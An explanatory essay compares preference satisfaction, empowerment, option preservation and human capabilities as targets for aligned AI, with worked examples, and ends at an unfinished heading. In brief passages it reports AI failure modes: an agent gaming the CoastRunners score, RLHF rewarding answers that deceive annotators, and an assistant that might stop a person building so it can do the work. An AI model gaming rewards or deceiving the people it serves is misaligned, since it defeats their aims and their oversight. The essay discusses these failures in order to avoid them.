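# Capabilities and open options versus preference satisfaction as the target of aligned AI

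## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act well toward the people they serve and affect. Much of its work is on how to build a system that reliably pursues what its designers intended. A more basic question is what the system should aim for. An assistant that manages someone's calendar, money or medical care could try to give them what they want, do what is good for them, or give them more say over how their life goes, and these are not always the same. Researchers have proposed four main targets for such a system.

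The usual answer is preference satisfaction, meaning that the AI should bring about what the people it serves prefer, now or on reflection. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines preferences broadly as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", so they include how a person ranks whole courses of events, with their risks, as well as what she would pick from a menu. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach to compare how well people live. The comparison is based instead on what a person has a real opportunity to do or be, whether or not she takes it up. An AI with this target would protect and widen her opportunities for things such as health, education and political life.

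Empowerment measures, in bits of information, how far a person's actions can determine what happens next, and it can be calculated without a list of worthwhile opportunities. An AI that aimed at it would put her in positions where her choices make more difference. Preserving options is the most cautious of the four targets, because the AI avoids making future states harder to reach or future goals harder to attain. Researchers have mostly written it as a penalty added to some other task, so it limits how the AI pursues a goal more than it supplies one.

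### Target and training

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) splits alignment into a technical question of how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative question of which values to encode. Choosing the target is part of the normative question. Engineers then train the system to pursue that target.

The distinction between the target and the training signal affects how to interpret evidence. Gabriel describes an agent that learned to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling to collect points, without ever finishing the race. The score was a poor proxy for the intended aim, so this failure is evidence against the training signal but not against the target. Likewise, suppose a recommendation system learns from clicks and leaves its users miserable. If clicks are a poor record of what people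 prefer, this is weak evidence against preference satisfaction. It is strong evidence only if users are still miserable when the system learns from an accurate record.

Still, the two parts are not independent. Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem first and add whatever values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning he concentrates on, maximizes a sum of rewards. That suits moral theories which also maximize something, but not rights, which are meant to hold however large the sum on the other side. Technical convenience also favors some of the four targets here over others, because engineers can compute some from a model of how the world works, while others need a list of what matters in a human life. Ease of computation is an advantage, but it cannot show that a target is the right one.

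### States, actions, rewards and bits

Most of the formal arguments use the language of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to the subject gives the standard definitions. An agent is whatever acts, here either a person or a machine. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. An action is a move open to the agent. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, though it may be partly random. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives either one action for each state or a probability for each action in that state.

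A reward function assigns a number to each step, based on the state and often also the action. An agent's objective is to maximize total reward, which is usually calculated with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Each reward is multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts for $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. OpenAI gives an intuitive reason for discounting (cash now is better than cash later) and a mathematical one (an endless sum of undiscounted rewards may not come to a finite number). The choice of $\gamma$ matters to a debate about open options because, if it is small, almost anything a person could do next year counts for close to nothing today.

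The value of a state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from there on if it follows a given policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ the state, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over random outcomes. The value of an action, written $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the same quantity when the agent takes action $a$ first and then follows the policy. "Value" here means predicted reward, not a person's moral values.

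An example shows how the two are related. Someone stands in a dark room with a light switch that works four times in five. She gets a reward of 1 when the lamp comes on and nothing after that. Her policy is to press once per step until it works, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Each press has a 0.8 chance of earning the reward at once and a 0.2 chance of leaving her in the dark one step later, so the value of the dark state satisfies $V = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, which gives $V \approx 0.976$. Waiting one step before she starts pressing has a value of only $0.9 \times 0.976 \approx 0.878$. The best policy takes the action with the highest value in every state, so she should press now. The equation for $V$ is a Bellman equation, which writes a state's value in terms of the value of wherever the agent lands next. Nearly every formal result about these targets uses one.

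An assistant usually does not know the person's reward function. It holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each reward function she might have, and revises it as it watches her. Russell points out that the assistant can average these candidates, weighted by probability, and treat the average as her true reward function only if no further evidence about her wishes can arrive. If she can still say or show more about what she wants, averaging discards information.

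The remaining concept comes from information theory. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells an observer about another. Suppose one person lays a coin on a table, heads or tails equally often, and a friend across the room looks at it. If the friend always sees it correctly, the look is worth exactly 1 bit. If the friend's report has no connection to the coin, it is worth 0. In between, say the friend misreads the coin one time in ten. The general formula is

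$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where $X$ is the side of the coin and $Y$ what the friend reports. The two matching cases each have probability 0.45, the two mismatches 0.05, and every product $p(x)\,p(y)$ is 0.25. The sum is $0.9 \times \log_2 1.8 + 0.1 \times \log_2 0.2 \approx 0.53$ bits. An error rate of a tenth thus costs nearly half the information, which is more than most people would guess.

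Mutual information also depends on what the first person does. If she always lays the coin heads up, the friend learns nothing from looking, however good the light, because the coin's position never varies. The capacity of the channel between them is the largest mutual information she could produce by changing how often she chooses heads or tails. With $k$ distinguishable choices and no errors, the capacity is $\log_2 k$ bits, which is 1 bit for two choices and about 1.58 for three.

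### The three-room example

An assistant would often act the same way under any of the four targets. Russell holds that even an assistant that aims only to satisfy a person's preferences, and knows nothing about what they are, will take "empowering" actions that give that person more options. Seeing where the targets differ requires an example with definite numbers, small enough to work through by hand.

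A person stands in a hall with three closed doors, which lead to a kitchen, a study and a garden. She knows which of the three places she wants to reach. Reaching it is worth 1, and reaching either of the others is worth 0. Her assistant does not know which place she wants and can choose among three actions.

FETCH takes her to the kitchen permanently. UNLOCK opens all three doors and lets her choose a room. She reaches the room she chooses with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05, because people misread signs and take wrong turnings. WAIT changes nothing, so she stays in the hall and the assistant can still choose FETCH or UNLOCK later.

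The example has two versions, which differ only in what the assistant believes she wants. In the confident version, it assigns a probability of 95 per cent to the kitchen, 3 per cent to the study and 2 per cent to the garden. In the doubtful version, the probabilities are 70, 20 and 10 per cent.

| | Kitchen | Study | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance she ends up there after FETCH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
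| After UNLOCK, if she chooses the kitchen | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After UNLOCK, if she chooses the study | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| After UNLOCK, if she chooses the garden | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Assistant's belief about her wish, confident version | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Assistant's belief about her wish, doubtful version | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In the vocabulary above, a state records where she is and whether the doors are open, and there are three possible reward functions, one for each wish. The targets use different parts of the table. Preference satisfaction requires all of it, including her beliefs. Empowerment measures how tightly her choice of door determines the room she ends up in, and does not require the last two rows. A target of preserved options compares the rooms she can still reach after the assistant acts with those she could have reached had it done something else, usually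 nothing. The capability approach requires knowing what the rooms are good for, which is not in the table. For example, if she has not eaten for two days, the kitchen matters more than the other two rooms.

The example assumes that her wish never changes, that the assistant cannot influence it, that nobody else wants the garden, and, unless one adds a discount factor, that delay does her no harm. In real assistance, all of these assumptions eventually fail.

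### A short history

The worry about a machine's purpose goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that anyone who uses a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with his warning. Researchers could already use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward function that would explain someone's behaviour, but the paper identifies two faults in this approach. First, the robot would adopt the person's reward function as its own, so a robot that learned how much someone wants coffee in the morning would start wanting coffee itself. Second, the technique assumes that the person acts as if no robot were there, when she might well slow down to teach it. The paper instead proposes what researchers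 now call an assistance game, in which the person and the robot share one reward function that only the person knows.

Stuart Russell, one of the four authors, built a wider programme on this idea. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists the programme's three principles: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The approach spread well beyond robots. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against it but calls it the dominant practice. The paper finds its assumptions in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's judgements of its outputs.

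Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment, a measure of an agent's control over its own situation, in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted one utility function that would serve any creature, so that designers would not have to invent a new one for every system and task. They noticed that sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more possibilities. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that a position with more available moves is better, other things equal. Klyubin and colleagues used the measure in two experiments to evolve the sensors and actuators of a simulated agent, and neither experiment involved helping another agent. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, trace the later idea of AI that empowers an individual person through work from 2017, 2020 and 2024.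 Between 2018 and 2020, other researchers developed penalties for closing off options. One of these, attainable utility preservation, discourages an AI from changing how well it could pursue other goals.

Sen formulated the capability approach in 1985, as *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) recounts, but it was slow to reach the alignment debate. In 2020, Gabriel compared six possible targets for alignment: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Under interests, he briefly suggested capabilities as a possible target, since they offer one account of what makes a life go well. He thought interests had much to recommend them, because an AI that served people's interests would not help them harm themselves and would be less likely to harm others. But he judged them incomplete as a target and moved on to values. Stealing may be in someone's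 interest without being permissible, and a theory of interests does not settle whose interests give way when they clash. London and Heidari developed the idea of capabilities as a target more fully in *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023). They argued that assistance must do more than repair a deficit in someone's capabilities. The repair must also help her pursue projects that add to her freedom or well-being, or the help can turn into paternalism or domination.

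In 2025 human power became an explicit objective for AI systems that deal with many people. Heitzig and Potham designed a measure of how many possible goals each person could attain, and how reliably, then combined it across people, giving extra weight to those with the least power. Their AI forms no belief about what anyone wants. It maximizes the total "softly", favouring better actions without always choosing the best one. That October, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied empowerment to language models that help people write code, again without inferring the person's goal. A month later, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examined how an AI that helps one person can reduce another's power.

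Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, reworked their proposal and proved that much of its mathematical form follows from stated requirements. They now name the capability approach as an inspiration and describe their measure of goal attainment as a hybrid of two earlier ideas for keeping options open. They criticize those earlier penalties for measuring what an action rules out from the AI's point of view rather than what people can still do. Their evidence so far consists of proofs and stylized situations, and they leave empirical tests to a companion paper.

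## The case for satisfying preferences

Heitzig and Potham's AI forms no belief about what anyone wants. Most alignment research starts instead from the intuitive idea that a good assistant finds out what a person wants and helps her get it. If she would rather be in the garden, the assistant learns this and gets her there. This idea is easier to defend than it first looks, because its defenders define "preference" broadly.

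In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell defines preferences over whole futures and writes that they "cover everything you might care about". Someone who wants her grandchildren to live in a free country has a preference in this sense, as does someone who would rather lose a chess game than have a machine tell her the moves. This breadth answers many objections of the form "but people also care about X", because X is included in the person's ranking of futures. However, nobody can observe such a ranking, so an assistant has to infer nearly all of it.

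Zhi-Xuan and colleagues break the wider outlook, which they call preferentist, into four theses:

- People behave roughly as if they were maximizing a utility function, a single number for how well an outcome satisfies their preferences.
- A rational agent maximizes expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI aligned with one person acts so as to satisfy her preferences as far as possible.
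- An AI aligned with several people does the same for their combined preferences.

They group these theses together and find that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. Only the claims about alignment specify what an AI should aim for. Someone could concede that people are poor maximizers and still hold that an AI should give them what they prefer, so it matters which thesis an objection addresses.

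### Kinds of preference

A man who buys cigarettes every day has a revealed preference for smoking over quitting, because that ranking would explain his choices. His actual preference is how he ranks the two in his own mind, and he may rank quitting higher. His informed preference is what he would want if he knew the risks and reasoned well about them. His idealized preference is what he would endorse after long reflection on what he values.

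Each step away from behaviour fixes one problem and introduces another. Gabriel notes that revealed preferences are available to a machine as data and well studied in economics, but they cover only the choices people really face, so they provide little information about emergencies. They also don't show why people choose as they do. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that someone who puts career ahead of relationships looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Informed preferences remove some errors, but Gabriel cites Hume's point that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harming oneself or others. As Edelman and colleagues argue, someone also has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions disqualify a choice, and the preferences themselves cannot settle that.

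Russell is best read as wanting AI to satisfy something close to people's informed or idealized preferences, using their behaviour as evidence. On that reading, the assistant can interpret the smoker's daily purchase as evidence about those preferences and need not treat it as an order.

### Why aim at preferences

If an assistant's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, her judgment prevails when they disagree about what would be good for her. The designers of a widely used assistant do not share most of their users' religions, ambitions or tastes, and they don't have to if each user's preferences determine what the assistant aims for. Russell adds that people cannot necessarily put their values and needs into words, so machines should respond to these "whatever they are". An official list of worthwhile things would omit whatever its writers forgot or never experienced.

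The view also has a precise theory behind it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a utility function can represent a person's preferences among risky outcomes if those preferences meet four conditions. She can compare any two outcomes (completeness). If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity). Her preferences vary smoothly with the probabilities (continuity). Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into both options never reverses her preference between them (independence). An assistant can then treat "do what she prefers" as a calculation and use it to weigh a likely small benefit against an unlikely large one.

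Russell argues that an assistant trying to satisfy someone's preferences will keep her options open anyway if it is unsure what she prefers. Of the arguments for preference satisfaction, this one bears most on the rival targets of capabilities and open options. Assistance games formalize this argument.

### The assistance game

In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined, chance first draws a starting state and a parameter $\theta$ that fixes what the person wants. She sees $\theta$. The robot does not, though it knows how likely each value was. At every step both of them see the current state and choose an action, then each sees what the other did and the state changes. The robot revises its belief about $\theta$ in light of her action, and play continues. Both players have the same objective:

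$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^{H}_t, a^{R}_t; \theta)\right]$$

Here $a^H_t$ is the person's action at step $t$ and $a^R_t$ is the robot's. The formula has no separate term for teaching or learning, but both increase the reward.

The paper illustrates the setting with office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. If she makes two staples, a robot that starts with no idea of her tastes and assumes she is simply making the items she values most will conclude that she favours staples in general and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, a robot that expects to be taught will make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses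 0.02 on the items she makes herself but gains 4.1 on those the robot makes.

The three-room example is simpler, because only the assistant acts under uncertainty. FETCH succeeds exactly when she wants the kitchen, so its value is the probability the assistant assigns to that. UNLOCK is worth 0.9 whatever she wants, because she reaches her chosen room nine times in ten.

| Assistant's belief that she wants the kitchen | FETCH | UNLOCK |
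|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 70 per cent | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The doubtful assistant opens the doors, and the confident one takes her to the kitchen. The assistant switches when it is 90 per cent sure that she wants the kitchen, which is also how often she reaches the room she intends. If she reached it only 60 per cent of the time, even the doubtful assistant would choose FETCH, which would score 0.70 against 0.60 for opening the doors. So this assistant leaves the choice to her only while it thinks she is more likely to reach the right room herself than it is to guess it.

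Waiting becomes useful if she can say what she wants in the meantime. Suppose she truthfully tells the doubtful assistant whether she wants the kitchen. With probability 0.7 she does, and it takes her there. Otherwise it opens the doors. The expected value is $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.97$, which is higher than for either immediate action. For the confident assistant the value is 0.995, so it should also ask if asking takes no time. But if asking takes one step and the discount factor is 0.9, the values fall to about 0.87 and 0.90, and neither assistant should ask. The same reasoning underlies the off-switch game, in which an uncertain machine has reason to let a person turn it off.

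For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the person already knows everything relevant to cut the computation by an exponential factor. Their method also works for people who are not perfectly rational. The largest advance came in *AssistanceZero*, where Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps people construct houses in Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work.

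A standard learning algorithm failed at this task. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lowered its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained one part of the network to predict the plan and the person's next move, and used those predictions to search ahead. With a simulated builder, the resulting assistant placed about 27 per cent of the house and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158. Real participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

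The team also tried rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might stop the person from building so that it could do the work. A shared reward removes that incentive. But the reward in this game counts only correct blocks, regardless of who places them. If someone enjoys building her own house, the designers have to include that in $\theta$.

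### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the rough practical form of the same idea. Annotators see alternative answers to a prompt and choose the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model to these choices, usually on the assumption that the probability of a choice $c$ rises exponentially with its utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

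The number $\beta$ measures how reliable the annotator is. At $\beta = 0$, she chooses at random. At $\beta = 1$, if one answer is worth one unit more than the other, she picks it about 73 per cent of the time. Finally, the engineers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

This version drops much of the assistance game. The annotator is usually not the user, and the system does not have to track what this particular user might want. Laidlaw and colleagues add that training can reward deception, because a misleading answer can win an annotator's approval, and that scoring one reply at a time discourages clarifying questions. These are faults in the training signal, not in preference satisfaction as a target.

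### Behaviour does not settle what someone prefers

Suppose a person walks from the hall into the kitchen. She may want to be there and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want to avoid the kitchen and be perfectly bad at avoiding it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can distinguish between such explanations.

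"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Every reward function is compatible with that policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce $\pi$ anyway. More data would not help the observer identify $R$, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict her perfectly. Talking to her would not help either, since what she says is part of her behaviour.

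The usual solution to this kind of problem is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Two of the simplest accounts are that she wants nothing and that she always wants exactly what she is doing. Also, for every sensible pair $(p, R)$, the reversed pair $(-p, -R)$, in which she pursues the opposite of her goals and always fails, is about equally simple. They argue, without proving it, that a sensible account of a human must be longer than accounts like the first two. It would have to include, for instance, how much irrelevant numbers change what she will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

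Their own reply is that an AI needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or how they err that can't be learned from observation alone. People evidently share some of these, because they often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming resource rationality, the idea that people make fairly good use of their limited time, memory and attention. An assistant that assumes this gives more weight to a decision someone thought about for a week than to one made in a hurry. It can also reject the hypothesis that a person who always ends up in the kitchen hates being there.

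That deals with the absurd cases, I think, better than with the hard ones.

Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, imagines a patient who refuses a painful treatment out of fear, although it would serve her overall good and she knows it. Wright worries that a preference satisfier would decide that she "really" wants the treatment and then push her into it. Russell's broad definition offers a defence, because her preference against manipulation counts too. Wright replies that the AI would still be treating her like a child who refuses her medicine. Whether her refusal expresses a preference or a lapse depends on assumptions about rationality that cannot be inferred from her behaviour. The preference view therefore needs some outside judgement about people, though less than a full list of goods requires.

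### Optimizing a proxy that leaves something out

Even with the right assumptions, an AI may work from an incomplete description of what someone values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when this is harmful. In one example, the designers of a recommendation system care about four quantities: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is their sum. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's objective because these are easier to measure.

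For example, if revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7, the total is 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement together, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls. If nothing can drop below zero, the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. This failure is easy to miss because the designers would see real improvement at first.

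The general theorem assumes that true utility and the use of resources both rise continuously with every attribute, and that the AI optimizes its proxy as far as it can go. Under two further conditions, any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives true utility below any level one cares to name:

- For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
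- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee this general, and it typically holds when each attribute has diminishing returns. The second condition explains why the recommendation example, which has a floor at zero, ends in a moderate loss rather than a catastrophe.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that there are ways to avoid the harm from optimizing an incomplete proxy. If the AI can hold every omitted attribute constant, improving a suitable proxy makes the person better off, although it is hard to protect things nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the proxy to cover what she currently cares about most. This guarantees improvement as long as the AI wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. Combining the two approaches leads to the best achievable state.

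These remedies fit Russell's programme well, since an assistance game never treats the current estimate of someone's preferences as final. The theorem also doesn't count against preferences in particular, because a list of capabilities with a gap in it, or a measure of control that misses something people value, would be an incomplete proxy too. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates the problem to one economists have long studied, in which an employer designs incentives for work she can only partly observe.

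### Values without a common scale

The objections so far concern finding out what someone prefers. A deeper objection is that a person may have no definite preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may prefer neither and yet not regard them as equally good. If she did regard them as exactly equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would make her prefer to move, but it may not. In that case her values are incommensurable, at least in this choice, and her preferences are incomplete.

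Some evidence suggests that this happens outside philosophy. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two decision-making experiments in which about half the participants made choices that do not fit standard models of rational preference.

A common defence of completeness is that people with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Suppose someone holds A, cannot compare it with B, and agrees to swap A for B. She also cannot compare B with A-minus, a slightly worse version of A, so she agrees to swap again and ends up with A-minus instead of A. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following recent work in decision theory, answer that she can refuse any option worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up A, she would decline A-minus, which prevents this kind of exploitation even though her preferences remain incomplete.

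A single reward number always ranks an AI's options, so an assistant might steadily steer a user towards emigration although she has formed no such preference. Engineers can avoid this by using a separate score for each value, or a range of utilities instead of one number, so that the system can represent options she hasn't ranked. This keeps preferences as the target but makes the theory less neat. It also leaves open what the assistant should do when she has no ranking, because satisfying her preferences gives no answer there. The issue rarely arises in shopping or travel planning, since people are usually willing to trade price against quality.

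### Norms suited to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI should follow standards appropriate to its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not presume to know what a user wants. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It may also refuse to help her harm others. Her preferences still matter a great deal, as information the assistant needs to do its job.

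Li gives the example of medicine, where nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, and physicians on accurate diagnosis. An AI trained on the pooled preferences of both groups could blur this difference, which matters to each role.

A preference theorist might try to get the same result by giving the AI a different reward function for each context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that an AI which adds up rewards across contexts has an incentive to steer its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy. A better reply for the preference theorist is to ask where the norms get their authority. If it comes from what people would agree to on reflection, it still depends largely on idealized preferences. If it comes from custom or from the company that sells the assistant, the norms may be bad ones. The proposal does add guidance for cases where someone's preferences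 are missing or malicious, since telling an AI to satisfy preferences gives it no guidance in the first case and the wrong guidance in the second.

### How developers train current systems

Current practice mixes the two approaches. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the dominant sequence in 2025 as pretraining on large amounts of data, fine-tuning on examples of good responses, and then RLHF or a variant of it. Li adds in a 2026 survey that the comparisons used in RLHF may come from people or from other language models, and that some developers use direct preference optimization, which trains on preferences directly. Edelman and colleagues describe a more recent shift towards writing values out as text, as in Anthropic's constitutions and OpenAI's Model Spec, and relying on the model to interpret them.

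Even the preference comparisons used in RLHF are less about personal preference than you would expect from their name. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators typically judge how well an answer follows instructions, or whether it is harmless, not whether they would want it in their own lives. In their view, RLHF already teaches models an approximate standard for how assistants should behave, but it is misleadingly described as teaching them preferences.

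Edelman and colleagues also find written values inadequate, because plain text doesn't specify what a value is or how one value supports another. A vague principle can therefore fail in a new situation and need patching afterwards. Laidlaw and colleagues would return to the assistance game. In the version they sketch, a simulated user has a task that the assistant cannot see, the two exchange messages, and a separate model judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the user, and could improve its chances of reward by asking a good question.

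## The case for human capabilities

An assistant that completes whatever task its user sets will do little for someone who asks for little. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) imagined a disabled man who has trouble getting about but is as satisfied as anyone else, perhaps because he is cheerful by temperament or expects a reward in the afterlife. Sen thought the man still had a claim to help with moving around, and that the leading theories of equality could not explain why.

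Utilitarianism, which maximizes total satisfaction, might even take money from him. Suppose he and an able-bodied neighbour share 100 units of income. Her satisfaction equals the square root of her income, and his equals half the square root of his. Total satisfaction is highest when he gets 20 units and she gets 80, because at equal incomes extra money adds more to her satisfaction than to his. He then has less income and also gets less out of it. A rule that favoured the least satisfied person would help an unhappy disabled man, but not this contented one.

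The political philosopher John Rawls compared people's shares of "primary goods", which include rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. The disabled man may have the same share as his neighbour, so by this measure he is no worse off. Sen called the focus on goods a kind of "fetishism". Goods matter because of what they do for people, and the same goods do more for some people than for others.

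The example is a weaker objection to Russell's version of preference satisfaction. A contented man may still rank a future in which he is mobile above the one he expects, and an assistant that knew this would help him. But he may also have stopped wanting what he has never been able to do. In that case, an assistant that aims only to satisfy his preferences has no reason to help.

### Functionings and capabilities

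Sen developed his alternative in his 1985 Tanner Lectures on Human Values. He compares two poor people. One earns and eats more than the other, but she is more undernourished because she has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen concludes that her standard of living is not higher, because it depends on the life she can lead with her food and income.

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, and a person's capability set contains every combination of functionings open to her. The combinations matter because a mother who could take a job or look after her children may not be able to do both.

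Two people can have the same functionings but different capabilities. In Sen's illustration, one person starves because she is too poor to buy food, and another fasts for religious reasons. Both may be equally malnourished, but only the second could choose to eat. An assistant that monitored only nutrition would treat them alike, while one that targeted capabilities would get food to the first and let the second continue fasting.

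In capability theory, conversion factors are the conditions that determine how much capability a person gets from a resource. They can be personal, such as metabolism or the ability to read; social, such as discrimination and gender roles; or environmental, such as climate and distance. Emanuele Ratti and Mark Graves, in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use the example of a bicycle, which greatly extends what its owner can do in the Netherlands but helps her little in a desert. Sen takes a subtler example from Adam Smith. Being able to appear in public without shame is the same capability everywhere, but the clothes it requires cost more in a rich society than in a poor one.

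### Sen's open approach and Nussbaum's list

Sen has never said which capabilities matter most. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he explains that people need to discuss which capabilities are relevant to each task, such as measuring poverty or assessing human rights, and how much weight they deserve. A "fixed and final" list also couldn't be revised as people learn more.

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, had argued a year earlier that a theory of justice needs definite content. She proposes ten central capabilities:

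| Capability | What a person should be able to do or have |
|---|---|
| Life | Live to a normal age |
| Bodily health | Have good health, food and shelter |
| Bodily integrity | Move about freely, be safe from assault, make sexual and reproductive choices |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Get an education, express herself, practise a religion, enjoy things |
| Emotions | Love, grieve and form attachments without overwhelming fear |
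| Practical reason | Form her own idea of what is good and plan her life |
| Affiliation | Live with others and have their respect as an equal |
| Other species | Live with concern for animals, plants and nature |
| Play | Laugh and enjoy recreation |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, own property and work on equal terms |

Nussbaum argues that a just society brings every citizen up to a threshold on each of the ten capabilities. A surplus of one cannot make up for a shortfall in another, so a government may not deny its citizens political rights in exchange for better health care. She does not set the thresholds and leaves much of the detail to each country's legislature and courts.

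Nussbaum's main argument against Sen is that freedoms conflict and that some of them are bad. A factory's freedom to pollute reduces other people's freedom to breathe clean air. Sen answered in a public discussion that freedom is always good in itself, though people can misuse it. Nussbaum finds this absurd in the case of an employer's freedom to discriminate by race, because the injustice is part of the freedom itself. Her argument also applies to an AI system built to widen everyone's options without regard to which ones matter, since it would have some reason to help that employer discriminate.

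Nussbaum also denies that the strength of people's preferences can decide which freedoms take priority. Some motorcyclists might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. She still holds that justice requires the right to vote but not the right to ride without a helmet.

### A garden with steps

In the three-room example, suppose the garden has steps and the person uses a wheelchair. UNLOCK still opens three doors, but it gives her only two new places to go. The open garden door is a resource, but it does not become a capability for her because of the steps.

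In this version, the assistant lays a ramp when it unlocks the doors. The table gives the chance that she ends up in the room she wants.

| Assistant's belief | FETCH | UNLOCK, no ramp | UNLOCK with ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (95 per cent kitchen, 2 per cent garden) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Doubtful (70 per cent kitchen, 10 per cent garden) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

To an assistant that satisfies preferences, the ramp is worth 0.09 in the doubtful version and nothing in the confident version, because there the assistant takes her to the kitchen anyway. If the target is capabilities, the case for the ramp does not depend on the assistant's beliefs about what she wants. Nussbaum's list includes moving freely from place to place. If getting outdoors is part of the minimum, the assistant should lay the ramp even when it is 98 per cent sure that she wants a different room. It should also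 reject FETCH, which will probably please her but confines her to one room permanently. The drawback is that the assistant may spend effort on a ramp she never uses.

### London and Heidari's model

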